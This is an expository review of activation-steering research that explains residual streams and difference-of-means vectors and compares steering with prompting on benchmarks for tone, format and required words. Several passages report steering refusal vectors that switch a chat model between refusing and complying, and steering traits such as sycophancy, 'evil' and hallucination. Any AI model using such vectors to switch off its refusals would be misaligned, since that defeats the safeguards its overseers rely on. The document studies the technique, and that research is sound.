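# Why activation steering works for style and tone but fails for exact outputs

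## What activation steering is, and what counts as an exact output

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing the model's internal state while it runs. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes while predicting the next word, without changing the model's weights or the user's prompt. A suitable vector can make a model more cheerful, more flattering or less willing to help. Attempts to force an exact output, such as a particular word, a layout, a set of facts or the one right answer to a question, fail more often. This suggests a rule of thumb that steering works for style and tone but not for exact outputs. The rule has exceptions. For example, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that make a model respond to a country's name with its capital.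 Whether the rule holds, and why, depends on what the network does with the vector.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

The models in this research are transformers, neural networks that predict text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and a stack of layers then revises that list. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, and it is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

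No layer overwrites the list. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers: what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some later layer cancels it. With h for the activation and ℓ for the number of the layer,

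h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head does two jobs. It computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier token; these weights are the attention scores. It also copies information from the tokens with high scores into the current token's residual stream, and this is the value path. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the two jobs with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later comes to the word "Aunt" again. The scores direct the head to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, and the value path brings "Sally" forward as the likely next word. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head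 at token i as

Σ (over j ≤ i) a_ij · x_j · W_OV

where x_j is the activation of token j, a_ij is the attention score and W_OV is a matrix that training has fixed. The scores come from comparing x_i with x_j through a different matrix, W_QK. Because the two matrices are separate, an intervention can change what a head copies and leave alone where it looks.

The other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a kind of memory lookup in which each unit responds to some pattern in the activation, and the stronger its response, the more of its own stored vector it adds to the stream. Because the middle step is non-linear, the same change to the activation can turn on one unit and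 have no effect on another.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation of the last token into logits, one score for every entry in the vocabulary. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred predictions, and a particular word appears in it only if the program picks each of that word's tokens at the right step.

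### The steering operation

Steering changes the activation at a chosen layer ℓ:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α moves h in the direction opposite to v. The layers after ℓ apply the same computation to h′ that they would have applied to h.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method's simplest form, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a new prompt. With this vector, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy, though, because the two words differ in more than sentiment.

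Contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs of prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), using multiple-choice questions with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; answer A gives consent and answer B withholds it. The researchers ran the model on the question once with each letter at the end, recorded the activation at the letter, and subtracted one activation from the other. This cancels whatever the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the question. The steering vector is the average of these differences across all the pairs.

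The general recipe does not need pairs. It takes N₊ examples with the property and N₋ examples without it:

v = (1/N₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/N₋) Σ h(x₋)

The result is a difference-of-means vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) build one for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. When the examples come in pairs, this vector equals the average of the differences within each pair.

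Researchers still have to decide where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects near layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model they tested. Most other work also steers at middle layers. The choice of token positions varies more. Turner and colleagues add the vector near the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the prompt, and Cheng and colleagues at every token of the prompt and answer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the network. A vector added at every position affects every prediction directly, whereas one added at a single position affects later tokens only through attention. Values of α can't be compared across studies either, because some researchers rescale v to a standard length and others keep the length the subtraction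 produced.

All these versions add the same v whatever the prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour the model would have shown anyway, so one value of α can produce different amounts of refusal in different contexts. The effect also depends on the activation that v is added to and on everything the later layers compute from the result, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes for fixed vectors in general. Some variation may not matter for a cheerful tone, but an exact target allows less of it.

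### Other ways to obtain a vector

To train a steering vector, researchers adjust v until the steered model gives high probability to example answers, or favours answers with the property over near-identical answers without it. Two other kinds of vector come from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. To make a function vector, Todd and colleagues average the output of each attention head in a small set over many prompts that demonstrate a task, then sum the averages. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses "task vector" to mean the complete activation of the final token in a prompt with examples. This activation replaces the corresponding one in a prompt without examples, whereas the other vectors shift the existing activation. (In older work, "task vector" means a direction among a model's weights.)

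Some of the earliest steering vectors were meant to produce exact text. Turner and colleagues recount that in 2022 Subramani and co-workers used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model reproduce individual sentences almost perfectly, with a separate optimisation for each sentence. Evidently, a single vector can force an exact string. It remains uncertain whether a vector made from a simple contrast between examples can do so, and whether one vector can give the right exact answer to many different inputs.

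### Concepts as directions, computations as circuits

Adding a vector is a reasonable way to change a model's tone if the model represents tone as a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts this way. The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": a linear classifier can read the concept from the activation, moving the activation along the concept's direction changes the output, and the activation is a sum of such directions. Steering depends on the second. Evidence for the first is much easier to collect, but it doesn't guarantee the second.

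*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. The strong version is false, because GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute and therefore uninformative, so Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their example is a small network that learned the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99 per cent accurate at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The mathematical proofs in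 this area cover only the last layer, while steering is usually applied to middle layers.

Some exact targets do have a direction in the model. In the survey, for example, the relation between a country and its capital appears linear in several models, although each country has exactly one right answer. The relation between a company and its chief executive does not appear linear in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and the researchers who compared the two relations linked the difference to how often the paired names occur together.

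A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, from input to output. For example, completing "Aunt" with "Sally" takes attention heads in at least two layers, because the later head uses information that an earlier one wrote into the residual stream. On this view, an exact answer requires components that compute the particular output from the particular input, and a steering vector contains none. Todd and colleagues accordingly describe a function vector as triggering a procedure in the model rather than performing it.

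The two ideas are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. If only directions mattered, the success of steering would depend on whether the target has a clean direction, not on whether the output must be exact. If circuits also matter, a vector can produce an exact answer only where the model already has a circuit for the task and the vector can activate it.

### Broad properties and four kinds of exact output

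A broad property is a quality of a whole text that many different wordings can satisfy. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, they counted a completion as a success if it contained wedding-related words, so either "bride" or "honeymoon" would count. An exact output is a target that few outputs satisfy.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that moves from style to exact output in three levels. The first level specifies an attitude, such as enthusiasm. The second specifies a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third specifies wording that a reader can check, such as the word "hooray". Another example starts with a more repetitive style, narrows to immediate paraphrase, and then to the characters "(i.e.,". Difference-of-means vectors do well on the first two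 levels and score near zero on the third. However, the paper's third-level examples are all required strings, which are only one of at least four kinds of exact target. Each kind requires something different of a vector, and a vector that fails on one may still succeed on another.

A *required string*, such as "Hooray", is the same for every prompt, so the vector does not have to depend on the input. The difficulty is more likely to be timing. The word should appear once, where it fits, but a vector applied at every position pushes the same way each time.

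A *format rule*, such as writing only in capitals, applies to the whole text, so one lapse breaks it. The tokens that satisfy it also change from step to step, because the model must choose the right words as well as write them in capitals.

*Knowledge* means a body of facts, such as the biography of a named person. If the model has already learned the facts, the vector only needs to bring them up. If it hasn't, the vector's few thousand numbers would have to supply the dates, places and events in a form that later layers can turn into sentences. Steering towards a topic achieves much less, because topic is a broad property and a text on the right topic can still get every fact wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known example of topic steering, in which strengthening one internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

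An *input-output mapping* assigns a right answer to each input, such as Paris to France or "cats" to "cat". Steering every input towards the same word doesn't work here, because the answer for France is wrong for Spain. The same vector has to yield different outputs, and the difference must come from the input and from circuits that already connect it to the answer. Models learn the mapping from country to capital in training. An arbitrary new mapping, such as one from countries to colours that an experimenter has picked at random, would be a harder test because the model has no existing circuit for it.

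The borders between these kinds are not sharp. Todd and colleagues include capitalising a single word among their tasks, and Hendel and colleagues turn "a" into "A". Both are mappings with a one-word or one-letter answer, whereas keeping a whole essay in capitals is a format rule. Success at these mappings is weak evidence of success at the format rule. Scores for broad properties can also mislead. Panickssery and colleagues measure much of their steering by the probability that the model gives to the letter A or B. The output is a single exact token, but the question has already narrowed the choice to two, so the test shows which attitude the model leans towards, not that the vector can make the model write something precise.

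Refusal fits neither group well. It looks like a broad property because many wordings count as a refusal, and Cheng and colleagues score it as one, by the share of answers in which the model complies. But a refusal is primarily a decision about the request, and once the model has made it, the wording tends to be a stock apology followed by a statement that it cannot help. When Cheng and colleagues projected the effects of refusal vectors on individual attention heads onto the vocabulary, they found words for declining, such as "sorry" and "never", together with words for harm and prohibition. The vector therefore seems to encode something about the judgement as well as the phrasing. Chat models are also trained both to comply and to refuse, so steering only has to switch them from one learned response to the other. Success with refusal is good evidence that a vector can reverse such a decision,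 but weaker evidence that it can control tone or exact wording.

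## How well steering hits broad and exact targets in benchmarks

SteerEval comes closest to directly testing broad against exact targets, because it narrows the same target in steps from an attitude to a required word. Steering vectors do about as well as a written instruction until the target is a required word, when the simplest kind of vector almost always fails. In other studies, steering has hit some exact targets, including lower-case text, double spacing and required words, but has done badly at impersonating Marie Curie, a broad target that many different wordings would satisfy. In early 2025, vectors scored far below prompting on the largest benchmark, but by 2026 the best steering methods had overtaken prompting on the same concepts.

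### From an attitude to a required word

Xu and colleagues cover sentiment, personality, and language features such as redundancy. Each of these three domains has eight targets at each level, and each target has 70 training questions, 5 validation questions and 30 test questions. Every question has two answers, worded as similarly as possible, one showing the target property and the other its opposite. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and people checked them. The model also rewrote the questions to invite some other response. For example, when the target is pride, "How did you achieve such great success?" becomes a question about the mentors and teammates who helped. A proud answer to the rewritten question is better evidence that the steering worked.

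The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added each vector at a single layer and used the validation questions to pick a strength for each target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then gave every answer a concept score from 0 to 4 for how accurately it conveyed the target. It also rated each answer on fluency and on whether it did what the question asked.

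The concept scores for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B are typical. In the table, RePS is a steering vector trained on the pairs of answers.

| Method | Attitude | Way of expressing it | Required wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 2.79 | 2.83 | 0.07 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.27 | 2.75 | 1.65 |
| Prompt that states the target | 2.87 | 3.15 | 2.57 |

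The difference-of-means vector's score does not drop between the first level and the second, but it falls almost to zero at the third. The other domains and models follow the same pattern. Averaged over the nine combinations in the main results, the vector's concept score is 2.78 for attitudes, 2.74 for ways of expressing them and 0.12 for required wording. (The averages in the paper's text are different because they include a fourth domain, on patterns of reasoning.) Performance therefore drops sharply when only one wording counts, rather than declining steadily as the target gets more specific. "Immediate paraphrase" is already a fairly specific instruction, but a writer can follow it in many ways.

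Training the vector recovers part of the loss. RePS averages 1.40 at the last level, about half the prompt's 2.66. The trained vector has the same form as the difference-of-means vector, so some of the failure must come from how researchers compute the vector and not from adding it. The recovery is uneven, since RePS scores 2.34 on required wording for personality in Gemma but only 0.72 for sentiment in Llama. RePS also reduces fluency, which falls from 3.70 without steering to 3.07 at the last level on the sentiment targets in the table.

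At the first level, answers steered with either kind of vector express the attitude more strongly than prompted answers do, averaging 2.78 and 2.97 against 2.57, but they follow the question less well. Xu and colleagues combine the three scores into a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. The two vectors and the prompt all score between 2.79 and 2.89 on this measure, so steering and prompting work about equally well for broad attitudes.

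For 18 of Gemma's 24 last-level targets, the search for a good steering strength in effect found none and ended at the lowest value. The answers stayed about as fluent and relevant as unsteered ones, so garbled text does not explain the near-zero scores at this level.

A more serious problem is that the last-level targets are rare as well as exact. The prompt used to generate them specifies features that are unlikely to appear unless someone asks for them, such as the botanical term "vernalization" used as a metaphor. Unsteered Gemma already scores 1.40 on the first-level attitudes in the table, half of what the difference-of-means vector reaches, but 0.00 on the required wording. The vector therefore only has to strengthen attitudes the model already expresses, but it has to introduce wording the model almost never writes. Testing exact but common targets, such as the word "great", would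 help separate the effect of exactness from that of rarity, but the design rules them out.

The prompt also has an advantage here because it contains the required string, which the model can attend to and copy at every step, while a steered model has no such text to copy. The scores also combine different kinds of constraint, since the prompt used to generate the constraints asks for some rules about layout, punctuation and length alongside rare words. We can't tell from the average whether the vectors fail equally on all of them.

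The model used as judge ranked the answers much as people did. When people rated 432 of the answers, the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.81 at the first level, 0.83 at the second and 0.96 at the last. It is easier to agree on whether a text contains "hooray" than on how enthusiastic it is. The sharp drop at the last level is therefore measured more reliably than the scores for broad attitudes.

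### Personality, public figures and format cues

Required wording is only one kind of exact target. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested others, including formatting and the impersonation of real people, as part of a comparison of 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. From these they computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour. As a baseline, they told the same model in words whom or what to be.

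| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. On their account, a Marie Curie vector changes the style of the answer but doesn't retrieve the facts of her life. The prompting score suggests that the model already contains enough information about these people to play them, and that the vector failed to retrieve it.

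The scores don't isolate knowledge, however. The judge applied a separate rubric to each figure and rated the whole impersonation, so an answer could lose points for speaking style, expertise or biography. The results for persona archetypes, such as pirates, also don't fit well with the explanation that vectors fail to bring up facts. Talking like a pirate takes some vocabulary and a few favourite topics but little factual knowledge, yet steering fell more than 20 points behind prompting on these archetypes too. A test that checked specific dates and events would provide better evidence for that explanation.

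Among the format cues, steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters. Both rules apply to a whole text, and a short program could check either one, so exactness alone does not explain the failure on capitals. The results may differ because double spacing requires the same small change repeatedly, while capitals require different tokens for each word. Bas and Novak did not test this explanation.

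The paper's two analyses disagree on which category steers best. Personality traits rank first in the comparison with prompting. In an earlier analysis of steering strengths, persona archetypes and format cues reach higher peak scores than personality traits and misaligned behaviour. One analysis uses the best score over a range of strengths and the other uses an average, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the paper does not reconcile them. Public figures score lowest in both analyses, so that result is more reliable than the first place of personality traits or the general rule about dispositions and knowledge that Bas and Novak base on the category averages.

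Even the high personality score needs some caution, because steered answers were less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Over all 50 behaviours, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 with prompting in the two models that the researchers prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 with prompting. A steered model that ignores a question about train times and describes its own worries would score well for neuroticism. Steered answers in SteerEval were more relevant. With a difference-of-means vector for a broad attitude, Gemma's answers scored between 3.28 and 3.84 out of 4 for following the question. Bas and Novak also used a single layer for all behaviours, and they suggest that formatting may respond better to steering at a different depth.

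### Format, length and required words

A program can check many exact targets without a model judge. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a script can check. To build a vector for an instruction, they ran the model on a request alone, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and then on the same request with the instruction added, such as to answer in valid JSON (a strict format for structured data). They computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the last token of each prompt and rescaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

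For format rules they did not fix the strength in advance. They computed it at each token position as

c = z̄ − h · u

where h · u measures how far the current activation h already points along u, and z̄ is the average of that quantity over prompts that contain the instruction. Adding c · u brings the activation to the level that is normal when the instruction is present. If the activation is already there, the vector adds nothing.

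The tests covered Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. With neither steering nor a written instruction, about 10 per cent of answers met the format rule by accident, for example because a short reply contained no commas. Steering alone raised this to roughly 30 per cent. With the instruction written in the prompt and no steering, 60 to 90 per cent of answers met the rule. The vector therefore conveys some of the instruction, but much less than the words do. With both, two of the four models followed the rules noticeably more often than with the words alone.

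The effect of steering varied widely between rules. In Phi-3, steering helped a lot with writing in lower case and highlighting parts of the text. It did little for an instruction to end with a particular sentence, because that sentence changes from prompt to prompt and a single averaged vector can't specify which one to use. The success with lower case is surprising given Bas and Novak's failure with capitals, since the two rules have the same structure. The difference may be because lower-case text is closer to what a model normally writes, or because Stolfo and colleagues adjusted the steering strength at every position.

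Stolfo and colleagues built a brevity vector from general requests such as "The answer should be brief". In one example, steering with it at a strength of 40 cut a film plot from 324 words to 23. They then gave Phi-3 written limits ranging from one sentence to five, and adding the vector made it keep to each limit more often. This is partly because any sufficiently short answer satisfies a limit such as "at most three sentences", so a general push towards brevity helps without setting an exact length. They also report positive results for exact lengths, which brevity alone explains less easily.

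Their results for required words conflict most directly with SteerEval. They made a separate vector for each word from only 20 examples, by adding requests like "please include the word" to unrelated questions. In both Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering with these vectors made the word appear clearly more often, whether or not the prompt also asked for it.

Forbidding a word was harder. The researchers first built vectors from requests to leave a word out. When they projected these vectors onto the vocabulary, the forbidden word was among the strongest tokens, and adding such a vector made the word more likely. They solved this by subtracting the vector for including the word. In one case, Phi-3 used "steps" despite a prompt forbidding "step", and with the subtraction it wrote "comprehensive guide" instead.

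So a difference-of-means vector can promote a required word. Two differences from SteerEval probably matter. First, "step" is an ordinary word, while the words SteerEval requires are rare. Second, Stolfo and colleagues took activations at the end of prompts that name the word, just before the model starts to answer. SteerEval's come from pairs of answers in which the required string takes up a few tokens at most. Neither study varies one of these factors while holding the other constant.

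Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, repeated the format tests with newer methods. They first compared activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Because a constant vector can't do this, they trained a version in which the model's activation sets the steering strength at each token, and compared it with fixed trained vectors. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the format rule. Only the last row has the instruction in the prompt.

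| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Method of Stolfo and colleagues | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Fixed trained vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Fixed trained vectors, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Strength set at each token, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

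A fixed trained vector at one layer barely changed the scores of three of the four models. Letting the strength vary from token to token, still along one direction in one layer, brought every model to between 55 and 66 per cent. This suggests that a suitable direction exists for many format rules, but that pushing along it with constant strength fails. Fixed vectors at every layer also did far better than a fixed vector at one. Evidence that steering fails on format therefore applies only to the method tested, which is usually the simplest one.

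Written instructions remain the stronger method overall, but the test is partly unfair to vectors because five of the instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections. A single vector for "several sections" can't specify whether the request is for two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, variable-strength steering beat prompting in two of the four models when applied at one layer, and in three when applied at every layer. Adding variable-strength steering at one layer to the written instruction raised Phi-3's score from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent and Gemma 2 9B's from 85.7 to 93.1, with a small loss of coherence.

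The same paper tests three broad traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Fixed vectors at every layer were enough to steer these traits. At equal coherence, their trait scores were higher than prompting's in Llama 3.2 3B (95.8 against 91.5) and Qwen 2.5 7B (83.6 against 71.6), but lower in Llama 3.1 8B (91.3 against 95.7). On format, fixed vectors at every layer scored 10 to 35 points below prompting in three of four models.

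The best way to train the vectors also differed. For traits, Heyman and Vandeputte got the best results by training the vectors to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. For several format instructions, this training hardly reduced the error, and optimising the output text directly worked better. They take this as a sign that some format instructions change the activations in more than one direction. The two sets of tests used different models, which weakens the comparison. But the researchers and the family of methods were the same, so the comparison is better evidence of a gap between broad and exact targets than one across unrelated papers.

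### Steering against prompting on hundreds of concepts

How well steering vectors compare with prompting depends heavily on how researchers make the vectors, as the history of one benchmark shows. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) drew 500 concepts for each test from the labels of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled data, to break a model's activations into thousands of features. Each feature is active on only a few tokens and has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Another language model writes each feature's label, a short description of what the feature responds to.

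Wu and colleagues built steering vectors for each concept from 72 responses they generated that contain the concept and 72 that do not. They used the vectors to steer Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B while the models answered general instructions. A language model then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three scores.

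Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894 over two layers in each model. The finetuning methods, which train the model's weights or small additions to the model, scored 0.615 to 0.741. The paper's own trained steering method reached 0.543, difference-of-means vectors 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. A plain trained steering vector came last with 0.026. Other trained vectors score far higher on the same concepts, so this result reflects the training set-up more than trained vectors in general.

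The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best at this, scoring 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, slightly above prompting at 0.929. But the same vectors were poor at making the model write about the concept. This result supports, at large scale, the warning that a concept can be linearly readable without being easy to steer.

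Most AxBench targets are neither clearly broad nor clearly exact. A topic can be expressed in many wordings, but the labels tend to describe features that respond to particular tokens, and Wu and colleagues note that these labels often miss high-level abstractions. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason prompting does so well on the benchmark. In SteerEval, vectors match prompting only where the target is broad, so prompting would have an advantage on a collection of narrow concepts.

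Later methods have closed the gap all the same. These are the scores that Heyman and Vandeputte list for layer-20 concepts in the two models:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector (RePS), one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate a prompt, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
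| The same with strength set at each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The concepts are the same in the second and last rows, so their narrowness can't fully explain the early results. Fixed vectors alone now beat prompting in the smaller model and nearly match it in the larger one. The best method leads because it expresses the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers are also noticeably less relevant. Vectors show the same trade-off for broad attitudes in SteerEval.

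Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute a different part of the original verdict, the poor score of sparse autoencoders. They argue that the features were better than their labels. To test this, they relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post, matched features to the tags they predicted best, and kept at most 50 matches per forum after filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features, choosing a separate strength for each.

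With the new labels, features from several forums performed about as well as LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. They still did not match prompting, whose score also rose. The improvement is evidence that the original test underestimated sparse autoencoders, but the targets also changed. Popular forum tags are familiar topics, and many different texts can be about baseball. The result therefore supports steering towards broad topics and has little bearing on exact outputs.

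LoRA's original scores were also a low standard for comparison, at 0.641 or less in every setting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, and 0.867 for an adapter that only shifts activations. The settings for each concept were chosen using the judge's scores on the other 499, so part of the rise since 2025 may come from better tuning.

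The judge adds some noise to all of these numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were on or very close to the requested topic but had received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did. The trial gave no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another, which suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

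Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence, because every steering result here comes from an open model of 9 billion parameters or fewer, released in 2024 or earlier. Researchers use open models because steering requires access to a model's activations. Size affects how steering compares with prompting. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, prompting improves by 0.344 on AxBench, while fixed vectors at every layer improve by 0.270 and go from slightly ahead of prompting to slightly behind. Two models from one family are too few to show a trend, and none of these studies tests whether required strings or format rules are easier to steer in larger models.

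## What a steering vector keeps from its examples and what it loses

The way researchers compute a vector explains part of the gap between broad and exact targets, since a trained vector did much better than a difference-of-means vector on SteerEval's required wording. A difference-of-means vector is an average, so it keeps what its examples have in common and loses what varies between them. A tone can be the same in every example, but the right answer usually changes with the question. This explanation fits input-output mappings well but required strings less well, because a required string is the same in every example. The average can also keep an unintended feature that the examples share, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

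### Averaging over examples

Each pair of examples gives one difference between activations. Part of this difference is common to all the pairs, and the rest belongs to that pair alone. For pair i,

d_i = s + e_i

where s is the shared part and e_i is the remainder. The steering vector is the mean over N pairs:

v = s + (1/N) Σ e_i

Averaging over N pairs leaves the shared part at full length. If the remainders point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the length of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 100 pairs, their mean is about a tenth as long as a typical remainder.

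Two dimensions are enough to show the effect:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences that agree | (2, 0.1) | (1.8, −0.2) | (2.1, 0.1) | (1.97, 0) |
| Differences that diverge | (2, 0) | (−1, 1.7) | (−1, −1.7) | (0, 0) |

All six differences are about 2 units long. In the first row they point in almost the same direction, so their mean is also about 2 units long. In the second row they point in three directions about 120 degrees apart, so their mean is close to zero.

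The first row resembles a shared tone. Suppose three pairs, about a holiday, a meal and a film, each contain a cheerful answer and a gloomy one. Cheerfulness moves the activation in much the same direction each time, and the small second numbers stand for other differences in wording. The second row resembles answers that change with the input. If the positive examples name the capitals of France, Spain and Italy, the differences point towards Paris, Madrid and Rome, and the mean points towards none of them. Increasing the steering strength can't help in the second row, because the mean is zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

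Real capitals would not cancel completely, because they at least have in common that they are all names of cities. The mean can therefore keep the identity of the task while losing the individual answers. The same reasoning applies to facts about a person. One answer in the style of Marie Curie might mention radium and another Warsaw, but all of them would share her manner of speaking. This would fit Bas and Novak's view that their vectors for public figures changed the style of an answer without bringing up the facts.

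Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples for a vegan persona. With more examples, the average difference between the positive and negative activations became smaller, yet the vector worked better and tolerated higher steering strengths. This follows from the formula, although they found it surprising. In a small sample, remainders that have not yet cancelled make the vector longer but do not point towards the persona.

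By this reasoning, though, the vector should keep a required string. "Hooray" appears in every positive example and in no negative one, so it is part of s. Cancellation between examples therefore can't explain why difference-of-means vectors scored near zero on SteerEval's required wording.

### Averaging over the tokens of an answer

A steering vector might also lose details when researchers average over the tokens in each answer. To compare two answers, they first have to reduce each answer's activations to a single vector. Some use only the last token's activations, and others take the mean over all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that the mean dilutes signals that are active in only a few tokens. In a 100-token answer, a one-token marker has a weight of only one hundredth in the mean.

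A greater steering strength would make up for a small contribution, but it also multiplies everything else in the vector. If the other 99 tokens also differ between the two answers, those differences can outweigh the marker unless there are enough pairs to cancel them. SteerEval's closely matched answers keep such differences small. Xu and colleagues do not state in the main text of their paper which token positions they used, so dilution is only a possible explanation for the near-zero scores.

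Other experiments confirm that the choice of position matters, although none uses a one-token target. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which studies reading concepts rather than steering, compares ways of detecting environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token worked best for environmental topics. For social and governance topics, the best method was to take each signal's highest value across all tokens, which avoids dilution.

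*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that steering towards a language works better with the mean over all tokens than with the last token. That makes sense for a property of the whole text, especially as the last token is often just punctuation. But a single token can work very well for a broad property. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), steering towards moods succeeded about 73 per cent of the time with vectors from one formatting marker in the chat prompt and 99 per cent with vectors from another.

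The position at which the activation is taken may matter as much as dilution. The activation at the token "hooray" is used to predict what follows the word, perhaps an exclamation mark. To make a model write "hooray", the vector has to reproduce the state that comes before the word. This may partly explain why Stolfo and colleagues, who took their activations at that earlier point, succeeded with required words, although their words were also more common.

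### Agreement between examples and reliable steering

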